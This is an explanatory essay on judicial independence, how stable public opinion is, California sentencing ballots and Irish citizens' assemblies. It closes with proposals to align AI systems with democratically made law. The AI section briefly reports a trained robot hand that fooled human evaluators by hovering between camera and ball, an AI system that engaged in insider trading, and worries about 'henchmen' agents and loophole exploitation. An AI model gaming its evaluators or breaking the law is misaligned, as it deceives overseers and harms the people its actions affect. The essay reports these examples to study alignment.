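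The government has since revised the system. Congress postponed the second round of elections from 2027 to June 2028, after the electoral authority warned that it couldn't manage them alongside the legislative and regional elections. A new commission will check candidates' qualifications. According to Independent en Español's *México* (2026), the plan also cuts each shortlist to four names, then to two by lot. This may produce better candidates and a ballot people can understand, but it gives voters less say.

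In *Reforma judicial*, Buendía Hegewisch, a newspaper columnist critical of the reform, reports that President Sheinbaum publicly accused a judge of freeing criminals and wrote to the Supreme Court about him, and that the new disciplinary tribunal then disqualified him. Buendía Hegewisch writes that the tribunal objected to how the judge reduced sentences and didn't allege corruption. If so, the judge lost his post for a legal opinion that the president disliked, and voters had no say in his removal.

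Supporters can point to faster work. Aguilar says that stricter screening has cut the number of cases reaching the Supreme Court by about 30%. But José Ramón Cossío, a former justice, told Rodríguez (*A un año de elección judicial, ministros y jueces no se han podido legitimar*, 2026) that a very large backlog remains and that the new judges can earn legitimacy only through their rulings. The election also continues to affect relations among the justices. One article of the constitution now rotates the Court's presidency by the number of votes each justice won, while another still lets the justices choose the president. El Financiero's *La Corte de los pleitos internos* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the runner-up, Lenia Batres, suggested that colleagues who criticised her draft ruling on a trademark were thinking about the succession.

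It is too early to say whether Mexico's elected judges decide cases differently when an election is near, because none has completed a term yet.

### The U.S. Supreme Court and governing majorities

The American political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that even life tenure keeps a court independent of majorities for long. In "Decision-Making in a Democracy" (1957), he examined the 78 cases in which the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down federal legislation. Opinion polls didn't exist for most of the period these cases covered, so he treated an act of Congress as evidence of what the governing majority wanted. He focused on rulings within four years of a law's passage, when the majority behind it was probably still in power. Of these rulings, 23 involved an important policy, and Congress eventually got its way in 17 of them, though it sometimes took as long as 25 years. Dahl concluded that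 the Court's dominant views are "never for long out of line" with those of lawmaking majorities.

Dahl attributes the Supreme Court's agreement with election results to turnover. Justices die or retire, and the president replaces them with people who share the president's views. This can happen even if no justice pays attention to election results, although Wilson (1993), in *The Role of Public Opinion in Constitutional Interpretation*, summarizes Dahl's view as saying that justices follow the election returns. Up to 1957, a new justice had arrived about every 22 months. Vacancies have since been less regular. Jimmy Carter appointed no justices in four years, while Donald Trump appointed three in his first term.

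Dahl's method also leaves out the Court's rulings on state laws, including the ones that struck down school segregation and bans on interracial marriage. And Congress is an imperfect stand-in for the public, because popular proposals often fail there.

Some justices have openly considered public opinion. In 1812, as Wilson recounts, the Court held that federal judges couldn't punish acts that no statute made a crime, and described the question as "long since settled in public opinion". In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), five justices kept the core of the right to abortion. Three of them argued in a joint opinion that overruling a decision like *Roe v. Wade* "under fire" would make the Court look as if it had given in to political pressure. Chief Justice Rehnquist argued in dissent that this reasoning also gave public opinion influence, because a decision would be safest while people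 were fighting over it, and the Court could reconsider it only after the opposition had faded. He added that justices are badly placed to measure how divided the country is.

Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022), in "A Decade-Long Longitudinal Survey Shows That the Supreme Court Is Now Much More Conservative Than the Public", compared the Court with the public more directly. In 2010, 2020 and 2021, they asked Americans for their views on the issues in each term's major cases, and placed the public and the justices on the same scale. In 2010, the Court was close to the average American, but by 2021 it was more conservative than most Americans and close to the typical Republican. Much of the shift came after Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg in October 2020. This fits Dahl's emphasis on appointments, but also shows that appointments can move the Court away from the public.

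Later polls on single rulings are more mixed. In July 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 57% of Americans disapproved of the decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. In an ABC News/Ipsos poll a year later, 52% approved of the decision against race-conscious university admissions and 32% disapproved. A court can also depart from public opinion while reducing its own control over the law. The abortion ruling was unpopular, but it gave voters and legislators more power over abortion, which Missourians then used to restore the right.

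### Protecting minorities and blocking reform

In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down bans on interracial marriage, which 16 states still enforced. In a Gallup poll the following year, 20% of Americans approved of such marriages and 73% disapproved. Most Americans didn't approve until the 1990s. The case is a clear example of judges who were insulated from public opinion protecting people whom the public disliked.

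The public was less hostile to the ruling than those figures suggest, though. When Gallup asked in 1965 about laws that made interracial marriage a crime, 48% of Americans were in favour and 46% were against. Many people evidently disliked such marriages but didn't want to send anyone to prison for them. Fourteen states had repealed their bans in the 15 years before *Loving*. The justices already had life tenure in the 1950s, but the Court avoided the question then by declining to rule on a challenge to the same Virginia law.

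Judges with the same protection from voters decided *Dred Scott v. Sandford* in 1857. Scott, an enslaved man, had lived with his owner on free soil and sued for his freedom. The Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that black Americans could not be citizens, and so had no standing in the federal courts, and that Congress had no power to ban slavery in the western territories. Hamilton had trusted independent judges to protect minorities, but here they ruled against one and overrode elected legislators. It took a civil war and two constitutional amendments to undo the ruling.

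In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a law that limited bakers to ten hours' work a day and sixty a week. Both houses of the state legislature had passed the law unanimously, but the Court thought it interfered with the freedom of bakers and their employers to make contracts. For three decades, the justices used similar reasoning to strike down some labour laws, though they upheld others. They abandoned that reasoning in 1937, after Franklin Roosevelt had won re-election with 46 of 48 states. Roosevelt also threatened to add up to six justices, but the deciding justice had cast his first vote for the change before Roosevelt announced the plan. The joint opinion in *Casey* gave a different reason for the change, that by 1937 most people could see that a largely unregulated market did not meet basic human needs.

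These cases show that life tenure sometimes lets judges protect an unpopular minority, and sometimes lets them harm one or block a reform that most people want. They don't show which is more common, because people remember these rulings for being dramatic. A longer list would have the same problem unless someone first decided which rulings to include, and that decision depends partly on what rights people have. For example, someone who believes in an extensive freedom of contract would count *Lochner* as a case where judges protected people from a majority.

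The justices can also rule both ways on the same question with the same job security. In 1940, the Court voted eight to one to let a school expel two Jehovah's Witness children who refused on religious grounds to salute the flag. In 1943, it ruled six to three that schools could not force children to salute. Two of the justices were new, and three had changed their minds. Life tenure left them free to reconsider an unpopular sect's claim in the middle of a war, but it had not led them to protect the sect in 1940.

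Assessing the effect of insulating judges from public opinion also requires knowing what less insulated judges would have done. California's supreme court struck down the state's ban on interracial marriage in 1948, nineteen years before *Loving*, although its justices had to face voters to stay in office. Missouri's supreme court abandoned its own precedents and ruled against Dred Scott in 1852, the year after voters elected its judges.

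A ruling also doesn't necessarily change much. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts can't bring about significant social change without help from elected politicians. He pointed out that ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, only about 1% of black children in the South attended school with white children. *Loving* was easier to carry out than desegregation because a couple needed only a clerk to issue a licence, while school boards had to reorganise whole districts.

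*Loving* probably made the most difference in states where opinion was most hostile. Alabama's ban on interracial marriage stayed in its constitution, without legal force, until 2000, when voters removed it, though about 40% voted to keep it. Without the ruling, an interracial couple there might have had to wait decades for legislators or voters to let them marry.

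## Telling lasting moral change from passing opinion

In Gallup's polls, approval of interracial marriage rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. That change has lasted, but a legislator in 1970 could see only the start of it, and had to decide whether it was a moral correction that the law should adopt or a passing mood to wait out. People who want law to follow voters' moral opinions tend to expect corrections, while those who want to insulate law from them tend to expect passing moods, as Hamilton did when he wrote of "ill humours" that soon pass.

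### Ulysses and the divided people

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him, however much he begs. The political theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Someone who expects to lose their judgement later acts now to limit what they can do then. A people seems to do the same when it entrenches a right in a calm period so that judges can enforce it during a panic.

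Elster later came to doubt the comparison. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he stresses that Ulysses binds only himself, while people who write a constitution often bind their opponents and people not yet born.

Waldron makes a related objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He imagines a woman, Bridget, who is torn between different views of religion. One day she settles on a strict faith, locks up her theology books and gives the key to a friend, with instructions never to return it. Months later her doubts come back and she asks for it. A friend holding a drunk man's car keys should obviously keep them, but Bridget is sober and has changed her mind on a hard question. A friend who refuses her takes the side of her earlier opinion against her present one.

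Waldron thinks constitutional rights are usually like Bridget's key. People have always disagreed about what rights there are, and the balance of opinion has shifted since the founding. He sees no reason to call the founders' majority the real people and today's majority a fit of madness. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out two more of Waldron's objections. One is that the people agreed only on abstract words, so judges lack the exact orders that Ulysses gave his crew. The other is that panics are short, so a procedure that delayed legislation would deal with them without giving judges the last word.

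Kis replies that if these objections make judicial review incompatible with self-government, they make an elected parliament incompatible with it too. Legislators are also a tiny part of the people, they also use their own judgement, and most citizens may disagree with what they decide. Kis also thinks perfectly calm people could have a reason to bind themselves if one procedure is more likely than another to reach correct decisions.

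The first reply is a good answer to anyone who takes the story of Ulysses literally, though voters can dismiss legislators but not most constitutional judges. The second shifts the question from whether the people were calm in 1791 and excited now to whether judges decide questions of rights better than legislators do, and Waldron found the arguments on that inconclusive. *Ulysses Rebound* rejects an assumption both sides share, that a commitment is real only if the person it binds imposed it. Rejecting it would answer Elster's worry, but supporters of entrenchment could then no longer say that the people had bound themselves.

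### How often opinion changes

Waldron's suggested delay works only if bad moods are short-lived. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) collected American polls going back to 1935 and found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked at least twice in the same words. On 58% of them, opinion never changed by as much as six percentage points. Of the 556 larger changes, 44% were below ten points. Only 13% were around twenty points or more, and those usually took many years. Page and Shapiro later expanded this evidence in their book *The Rational Public* (1992).

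Quick reversals were even rarer. Pollsters had asked 173 of the questions often enough to detect reversals, and opinion fluctuated on 31 of them (18%). Opinion counted as fluctuating if it made two significant moves in opposite directions within two years, or three within four years. Page and Shapiro could explain nearly all the changes by wars, recessions, social trends or news. For example, support for legal abortion grew as more women took jobs and as Americans learned that thalidomide and rubella caused birth defects.

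Barabas, in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, objects that Page and Shapiro's six-point test ignores how many people each pollster interviewed. If two polls each cover 1,500 people who are about evenly divided, a shift of just under four points is too large to attribute to chance. So Page and Shapiro missed some real changes, but there are few four-point shifts a legislator would need protection from.

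A more serious problem is that overall support can stay stable while individuals change their opinions. Druckman and Leeper (2011), in *Is Public Opinion Stable?*, discuss the Patriot Act, which gave American police and intelligence agencies wider powers after the attacks of September 2001. Support for it hardly changed over the years, yet people gave quite different answers depending on whether the question mentioned terrorist plots or private telephone calls. If 40% of people become more favourable between two polls and 40% become less favourable, the average may not change.

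Druckman and Leeper also warn that stable opinions aren't necessarily better. People with strong views look for evidence that confirms them and argue away the rest, which is partly why their opinions last. Anyone who judges moral views by how long they last will therefore accept old prejudices, such as the islanders' distrust of the sect.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, look at the arguments behind an opinion instead of its age. They asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side of 33 moral issues, and compared the answers with surveys from 94 societies since the 1980s. Views that people could defend by appealing to harm, fairness or liberty tended to gain support (the correlation was 0.63). Worldwide, the odds that someone thought homosexuality justifiable nearly doubled every decade.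 But the prediction failed badly on immigrants' rights, where support for giving immigrants the same rights as citizens fell even though arguments from fairness favour it.

This gives a legislator some reason to expect that growing tolerance of divorce will last. It's a rough guide, since a correlation of 0.63 leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. Strimling and colleagues also collected the ratings after most of the changes in opinion had happened, so those changes may have affected which arguments people find fitting. And the guide is little use for sentencing, where one side worries about harm to victims and the other about harm to prisoners.

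### Punitive opinion and prisons

Opinion on punishment has moved in long waves. Enns (2014), in *The U.S. public's support for being tough on crime*, combined 33 survey questions, asked 381 times between 1953 and 2010, into one measure of how punitive Americans were. This measure rose and fell closely with the yearly change in the incarceration rate (a correlation of 0.82), and the relationship held after he allowed for crime, drug use, inequality and the strength of the Republican Party. He estimates that if the public had stopped becoming more punitive in the mid-1970s, there would have been about 185,000 fewer incarcerations a year. Two series that each rise for decades can match by coincidence, but Enns also found that public opinion moved before Congress began holding more hearings on crime, so politicians weren't simply leading it.

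Enns worries that this was tyranny of the majority more than healthy democracy, because most prisoners were white in the 1950s and most are now black or Latino.

Gallup found that 83% of Americans in 1992 thought the justice system was not tough enough on crime. That share fell to 65% in 2003 and 41% in 2020, then rose to 58% in 2023. Support for the death penalty, also measured by Gallup, fell steadily from 80% in 1994 to 52% three decades later. No poll in 1994 could have shown which of these two opinions would fall and then rise again.

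Hamilton and Waldron both assume that the public moods worth guarding against are brief. The punitive mood grew for around twenty years, so a delay of a year or two would have barely affected it.

### California's sentencing votes

On 7 March 1994, California's governor signed a "three strikes" law. Eight months later, Californians voted on an identically worded initiative. The Los Angeles Times' *Decision '94 / Special Guide to California's Elections* (1994) explained that the initiative's only effect would be to require a two-thirds vote of legislators to amend the law. Voters were making the law harder to change at the height of the public anger that had produced it.

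Much of that anger was about Polly Klaas, a twelve-year-old whom a man with a long criminal record had kidnapped and murdered in 1993. Her father, Marc Klaas, thought the law went too far. UC Law SF (1994), a law school whose library keeps an archive of ballot measures, lists him among the authors of the official argument against it. It passed easily, and Californians have been voting on how harshly to sentence people ever since:

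| Year | Measure | Effect | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Proposition 184 | 25 years to life for a third felony of almost any kind, after two serious or violent ones | 71.8% |
| 2000 | Proposition 36 | Treatment instead of prison for drug possession | 60.9% |
| 2004 | Proposition 66 | Would have restricted three strikes | 47.3% |
| 2012 | Proposition 36 | Restricted three strikes | 69.3% |
| 2014 | Proposition 47 | Lighter penalties for minor theft and drug crimes | 59.6% |
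| 2016 | Proposition 57 | Earlier parole for many prisoners | 64.5% |
| 2020 | Proposition 20 | Would have toughened theft and parole rules | 38.3% |
| 2024 | Proposition 36 | Felony charges for repeated theft, longer sentences for some drug crimes | 68.4% |

(California reuses its numbers, so the three measures called Proposition 36 are unrelated.)

Some of this was public opinion swinging back and forth. Polls had suggested that the 2004 reform would pass overwhelmingly, but opinion turned in the last days of the campaign, according to Wikipedia's *2004 California Proposition 66*. Eight years later, a similar reform won by more than two to one.

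But the votes were about different things. In March 2000, Californians increased penalties for gang crimes, and that November they replaced prison with treatment for drug possession. The 2024 measure made it a felony to steal goods of any value after two earlier offences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters approve anti-crime ballot measure Prop. 36* (2024). It also reversed some of the 2014 changes, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *What Are Some Significant Changes in Law to the Criminal Justice*, an official list of reforms. It did not bring back life sentences for people whose third felony was minor. Voters have changed their minds about those sentences once, and so far the change has lasted.

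A change of policy also doesn't have to mean a change of values. California's violent crime rate fell from 532 to 423 per 100,000 people between 2006 and 2012, according to IVN's *California criminal justice and prison reform initiatives* (2025). A voter who always thought prison is justified only when it keeps people safe could have voted for three strikes in 1994, for the reform in 2012 and for tougher penalties in 2024, after videos of shoplifting gangs persuaded her that theft was out of control. Her values would have stayed the same even if she was wrong about the facts each time.

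But waiting for opinion to settle prolongs the harm a bad law does. By 2012, nearly 3,000 people were serving life terms under California's three-strikes law for a third felony that was neither serious nor violent. Those sentenced in the law's first year had been in prison for eighteen years.

### Supermajorities, repeated votes and sunset clauses

Several devices slow opinion down or test it without giving the decision to professionals. They guard against different dangers:

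| Device | Worry it answers | Cost if the old law is unjust |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | A slim majority may force a change on everyone else | Most voters may want the law gone and be unable to remove it |
| Two votes, years apart | People may vote in anger | The law's victims wait for the second vote |
| Sunset clause | A law may outlive the mood that produced it | A reform may lapse and the old law return |
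| Citizens' assembly or deliberative poll | Voters may not have heard the other side | Preparation takes time, and politicians can ignore the result |

A supermajority requirement tests how many people want a change, not how long they will want it. Three strikes would have cleared a two-thirds requirement in 1994, while the 2014 reform would have missed a 60% requirement by less than half a point. In Ireland, 66.9% of voters put a ban on abortion into the constitution in 1983, and 66.4% voted to remove it in 2018. A two-thirds rule would have allowed the ban and then blocked its removal. Florida's 60% rule stopped the state's abortion rights amendment in 2024, but only 57.8% of voters had approved that rule in 2006.

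Requiring repeated votes is a direct way to test whether an opinion lasts. In Nevada, an amendment proposed by citizens must win at two general elections in a row. In 2022, 53% of voters approved a new system for electing officials, but in 2024, 53% rejected it, so it never took effect. The rule is supposed to catch weak preferences like this one. But Nevadans also voted twice to ban same-sex marriage, by 70% in 2000 and 67% in 2002, and then repealed the ban with 62% in 2020. The two years between the first votes were far too short to reveal a change in moral opinion that took most of a generation.

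A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. Most of the British public wanted to keep the death penalty in 1965, so Parliament used a sunset clause to abolish it for murder for five years, which gave people time to see whether murders rose sharply without it. In December 1969, the House of Commons voted by 343 to 185 to make abolition permanent. If the vote had gone the other way, hanging would have returned in 1970 without a new law.

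Sunset clauses put the burden on those who want to keep a new law, so they suit laws legislators pass in a panic. But they don't always lead to much reconsideration. Congress gave 16 provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Sunset clauses also don't help with old laws that were passed without them.

### A deliberative poll on crime

Unlike these devices, a deliberative poll tries to give voters more information. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first one, which was held in Manchester in 1994 and was about crime. About 300 people from a national sample took part over a weekend. Afterwards, the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime had fallen from 57% to 38%. The share who were strongly against sending a sixteen-year-old first-time burglar to an ordinary prison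 had risen from 33% to 50%.

Mike Hough and Alison Park analysed a further survey of the participants, taken ten months later, and found that some of the change had lasted, even though a weekend in a hotel with television cameras could easily produce a temporary mood.

The organisers still choose the experts and write the briefing papers, so they have some influence over where the discussion goes. The other fifty million or so British people had not taken part in the Manchester discussion, and Britain's politicians spent the following years competing to be tough on crime. A legislator who followed the 38% would have been acting on considered opinion and would probably have lost votes for it.

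### Ireland's assemblies and referendums

Ireland connected deliberation to a real vote. In 2016, it set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen people, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, and asked it first about abortion. The members met over five weekends and heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision. In April 2017, 87% of those voting said the constitutional ban should not stay as it was, and 64% thought abortion should be legal without a woman having to give a reason, at least early in pregnancy.

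Many politicians thought this went much further than the public would accept. A parliamentary committee then studied the question and recommended repeal, and the government announced it would legislate for abortion on request up to twelve weeks. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted for repeal, on a turnout of 64%.

The assembly seems mostly to have shown politicians that Irish opinion had already changed, rather than changing it, and to have made it somewhat safer for them to act. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. If this reading is right, the assembly did less to restrain a passing mood than to end a delay that had gone on too long.

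In March 2024, on a turnout of only 44%, Irish voters rejected two more amendments that had started in a citizens' assembly. One would have extended the constitution's protection of the family beyond marriage to other "durable relationships", and 67.7% voted against it. The other would have replaced a passage about women's "life within the home" with one about care by family members, and 73.9% voted against it.

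These results don't show that the public disagreed with the assembly's values. Its members had wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government's version said only that the state would "strive" to do so, and some disability campaigners opposed the amendment because it promised so little. Others disliked the vague phrase "durable relationships", or wanted to punish the government. An important difference between an assembly and a court is that voters could reject these changes. If judges had made them by interpreting the constitution, opponents would have had to organise an amendment of their own.

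### Who pays for the delay

The Irish ban lasted 35 years. Between 1980 and 2016, at least 170,000 women and girls gave Irish addresses at abortion clinics abroad. People who think the ban was unjust will count those journeys as harm caused by waiting until everyone could be sure that opinion had really changed, while people who think abortion kills a child will think the law saved lives in those 35 years and wish it had been harder to repeal.

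A delay would do less harm if it applied only to laws that create new punishments or take away a right, and repeals could pass at once. California would then have had to vote twice on three strikes but only once on the reform, and fewer people would have served those life terms. This works well enough for sentencing, where both sides can agree on which law is harsher. In the abortion dispute, each side believes the other's law takes away somebody's right, so they would also disagree about which law has to wait.

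## The proposal to teach AI a society's values from its law

Legislators who aren't sure that a change in opinion will last can wait or hold another vote, but a company about to release an AI system can't delay until people agree, because the system will act on some values from its first day. AI alignment is the work of making such systems do what people intend, within limits that others can accept. The companies that build the systems now mostly choose those limits themselves.

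In *Law Informs Code*, John Nay (2023) proposed teaching AI a society's values from democratically made law. He had first circulated the idea in 2022, when he was a fellow at a Stanford centre for computing and law. He grants that law partly reflects who has held political power, and so is "not a perfect aggregation of citizen preferences". But he thinks it is the most legitimate source of a society's values that a computer could use.

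### What the user wants and what others are owed

Nay starts from a problem that AI developers share with people who draft contracts. Developers often train an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, by scoring its actions in sample situations. They can't score every action in every situation, so the agent may find a way to score well that nobody wanted. In one of Nay's examples, developers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball while human evaluators watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked to the evaluators like grasping.

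The parties to a contract can't foresee everything either, and courts fill the gaps with standards such as "reasonable" care. Even precise rules can give inconsistent results when people turn them into code. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to enforce simple speed limits. When the researchers ran the programs on the same driving data, the number and type of tickets varied significantly.

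Say a landlord asks an AI agent to rent out and maintain a block of flats. One night a pipe bursts, and the only available plumber charges triple. The landlord's instructions don't cover this, but an agent that had learned how courts fill such gaps could work out that a reasonable manager would pay.

Nay also wants agents to learn fiduciary duties, which bind trustees and investment advisers because they know more than the people they serve. A fiduciary must put the client's interests first, so an agent could not choose a plumber who pays its developer a commission. Any gain a fiduciary makes from the relationship normally belongs to the client unless the client agrees otherwise, so the fiduciary has a reason to disclose it.

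All this protects only the landlord. A perfectly loyal agent might turn away applicants whose religion the landlord dislikes. To prevent that, Nay relies on public law, which includes criminal law and the American ban on religious discrimination in housing. The agent would use contracts and legal standards to learn what its user wants, and public law to learn what it must not do to other people.

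Only the public-law half of this plan depends on law summing up a society's values. Methods for filling gaps in a contract could help an AI agent even in a country whose legislators ignore voters.

### Turning law into training data

Nay thought that legal texts could supply millions or even billions of training examples, each consisting of a situation, an action and a judgement of the action. A ruling against a landlord who kept a tenant's deposit contains all three. Developers could use such examples to adjust the scores an agent gets during training, or to make some actions more likely than others before that training starts. They could also turn laws into constraints that rule out some actions, and pay lawyers to correct the agent's mistakes.

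Nay expected developers to use contracts and standards mainly to score an agent's actions, and public law mainly to constrain them. If turning away a religious applicant only lowers the agent's score, the agent may still do it when another applicant offers enough rent, whereas a constraint would rule it out.

Much of this plan was designed for the technology of 2022. Nay wrote that no AI system yet had the general legal reasoning skills of an expert lawyer, and suggested tracking progress with bar exams and contract analysis. Three years later, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) observed that leading systems could already search for relevant statutes and reason with some reliability about laws written in ordinary language. Developers therefore don't have to convert a whole legal code into scores or software. The landlord's agent, for example, can look up the housing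 law before it answers an applicant.

But an agent that understands a law may still break it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, cite an experiment in which an AI system engaged in insider trading. They add that most tests measure how well AI systems do legal work, and few measure whether they obey the law while doing other tasks.

Nay's 2025 restatement, *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, keeps the main argument but narrows the technical aim to building legal concepts into specialised legal and regulatory systems, which would act as guardrails for other AI agents. For example, the landlord's agent might draft an eviction notice, and a separate system would check it against housing law. Nay has a commercial interest in this approach because he founded and runs Norm Ai, which sells AI for regulatory compliance.

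Nay acknowledges several unsolved problems. Public law consists mostly of prohibitions, so it's unclear how much an AI system could learn from it about which goals to pursue on society's behalf. Nobody has a good method for deciding how much weight to give each law as evidence of what people value now. An AI system might also find and aggressively exploit legal loopholes. Nay worked out the proposal only for American law.

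### Philosophers, crowds and polls

Nay gives six reasons for not building AI around a theory from moral philosophy:

1. No ethical theory is precise enough to build into a machine.
2. Philosophers have no rigorous way to test their theories, and there is little data on what happens when people apply them.
3. Reasonable people disagree about which theory is right, and philosophy has no settled precedents.
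4. Even if developers agreed on a theory, they would have no way to bring everyone else round to it.
5. Nobody has an accepted procedure for revising the theory as moral views improve, whereas legislatures amend laws.
6. Companies want to avoid liability, so they have a commercial reason to use AI that knows the law. They have much less reason to use AI that is as moral as possible.

Lawyers disagree about hard questions too. Nay answers that a court can settle a legal dispute, while no institution can settle a philosophical one. That is true, but a court settles disputes through its authority, which doesn't make its answers right or popular. Like Waldron's case for majority voting, Nay's point is a better reason to obey the law than to learn values from it.

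The point about liability has little to do with values. A company that only wants to stay out of court has good reason to make its AI follow the laws that prosecutors and rivals enforce, but hardly any reason to make it follow the rest.

Some researchers have instead trained AI systems on ordinary people's moral judgements. One such system, Delphi, was trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Nay objects that there is no accepted way to decide which of these judgements an AI system should copy, and that they go out of date almost immediately. He also argues that common-sense morality often fails when people judge groups unlike their own. But people with the same failing elect the legislators who make the law. Nay accepts that some laws are prejudiced and that law does not cover much that people care about, so he would use ethics as a secondary guide in those cases.

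He calls polls "arguably" the second-best source of information about citizens' attitudes. Pollsters ask only about mainstream issues, rarely produce local results, and can change the answers by rewording the questions. He trusts statutes more because, as McAdams argues, legislators who misjudge voters may lose their seats.

He is right that statutes cover far more questions than polls do, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. But the argument depends on legislators being afraid of voters, and Matsusaka found that state legislators who couldn't run again voted much like those who could.

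### From consensus ethics to a lower bound

Among the others who want AI systems to follow the law, Johnston (2023) makes the largest claim about what law is. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* asserts the "essential equivalence" of democratic law and consensus ethics. He thinks both express shared values that people have reached through reasoning and negotiation. Nay keeps ethics as a separate, secondary project, but Johnston sees no need to. He wants AI to do "as we legislate, not as we do". In his scheme, each body of law has a core of moral values, which express its spirit, and a much larger shell of detailed rules. AI systems would favour the core when the two conflict.

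Johnston defines law broadly enough to include contracts, professional codes and even the rules of chess. He also admits that legal systems suffer from bias, corruption and delay, and he would prioritize improving them over further AI development. His claim of equivalence is hard to reconcile with these flaws. He writes that democratic law represents shared values, and then that it *should* reflect the agreement of a large majority of those affected, the same shift from fact to advice that Bix found in Savigny.

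Johnston's remedies for conflicts between law and public opinion include amending the law and, where false information or bad actors have misled the public, reaffirming the values already in the law. Choosing between these remedies requires a standard for judging whether the law or the public is wrong, and law and public opinion can't both be that standard.

O'Keefe and colleagues make a more modest claim. They want AI agents to be loyal to their users but to refuse illegal orders. They worry most about "AI henchmen", agents that will do anything they are told. A government staffed by henchmen could abuse its power more easily than one staffed by people, some of whom would refuse. Suing afterwards is often a weak safeguard, because legal immunities protect many officials. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore impose legal duties directly on AI agents, including core parts of constitutional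 and criminal law, and require developers to design agents that fulfil them, at least in high-stakes work such as government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that more than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the idea.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to developers' own choices as a source of values for AI, and use Google's Gemini to illustrate the problem with developers' choices. In early 2024, after Google tried to make Gemini's pictures of people more diverse, Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Many people concluded that employees of AI companies were building their own politics into their products. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that law's moral legitimacy is imperfect, but think that in a republic law has more legitimacy than a developer's values.

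Their solution would have worked in the Gemini case mainly because American law doesn't restrict such pictures. An agent limited only by law would have drawn whatever soldiers the user wanted. Following the law leaves a great deal up to the user, including many things that most people would consider wrong. If the landlord wants to raise an elderly tenant's rent by 40% and the state doesn't limit increases, the agent will send the letter announcing the increase.

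Kolt and colleagues claim less for law than Johnston does. They see it as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical behaviour because they think it covers only a small part of a community's values. Developers would therefore need to add others, such as concern for users' long-term wellbeing. An AI system with both would never break the housing law to please the landlord, and might also object to the rent increase.

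Kolt and colleagues' case for using law rests mainly on how people make it. In a democracy, members of the public can lobby legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. A company can write rules for its AI system without any of this. They also see uses for law that don't depend on what any statute requires. An AI system told only to "respect privacy" could interpret that instruction as a judge interprets a vague statute, by looking at similar cases and asking what the instruction is for. The law on employees and other human agents could help developers decide when an AI agent should ask before acting.

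These proposals ask different things of law:

| Proposal | What law is for | Must it sum up people's values? | Must it be legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston | The main source of an AI system's values | Yes | Yes |
| Nay, on public law | A record of what a society forbids and why | Yes, at least roughly | Yes |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | A limit on what a loyal agent will do | No | Yes |
| Kolt and colleagues, on legal rules | A minimum that developers add to | No | Yes |
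| Nay and Kolt and colleagues, on legal methods | Ways to interpret instructions and delegate tasks | No | No |

A reliable poll might show that 60% of a country's people would let landlords turn away tenants because of their religion, though the law forbids it. Johnston would consider this a serious problem, because the law would no longer match the consensus. Nay's agent would obey the law but might draw the wrong conclusion about what people value. For O'Keefe and colleagues, the poll would change nothing, because legislators made the law by a fair procedure and the agent should obey it until they repeal it.

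Legitimacy is easier to establish than a match with public values, but laws can lack it too. On the island that bars members of a small sect from teaching, a head teacher might ask an AI agent to shortlist applicants. If the agent must follow every law a majority passed, it will leave out the sect's members. Kolt and colleagues write that an AI system clearly should not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and they suggest international human rights as one possible standard. They find other cases harder, such as a tax that mainly hurts a minority with too little power to challenge it. They also warn that AI systems that choose which laws to obey could erode the rule of law.

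Making an exception for unjust laws weakens the appeal of following the law, which was that nobody at an AI company would have to decide which values count. Somebody now has to decide which laws are unjust. The exception can be narrow, though. Ruling out help with slavery is a moral judgement, but very few people would dispute it.

### What developers have published

The leading developers' own rules come closest to treating law as a minimum. Kolt and colleagues report that OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws. It also contains a "chain of command", which ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses and users. Some of its principles go beyond the law, such as an instruction to "uphold fairness". Kolt and colleagues complain that OpenAI explains this principle with only a few brief scenarios, whereas a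 court would have hundreds of earlier cases to draw on.

Anthropic has moved away from legal texts. The first constitution for its Claude models, published in 2023, took some principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues note that the 2026 revision no longer incorporates such texts. It relies more on explaining Anthropic's reasons and on the model's own judgement. In it, Anthropic writes that conscience and professional standards serve as a backstop when the law allows something terrible or changes for the worse, and that it wants Claude to have such a backstop too. An AI system that had learned all its values from the law would not have one. Anthropic also wants Claude to support checks on power whether or not a law requires them.

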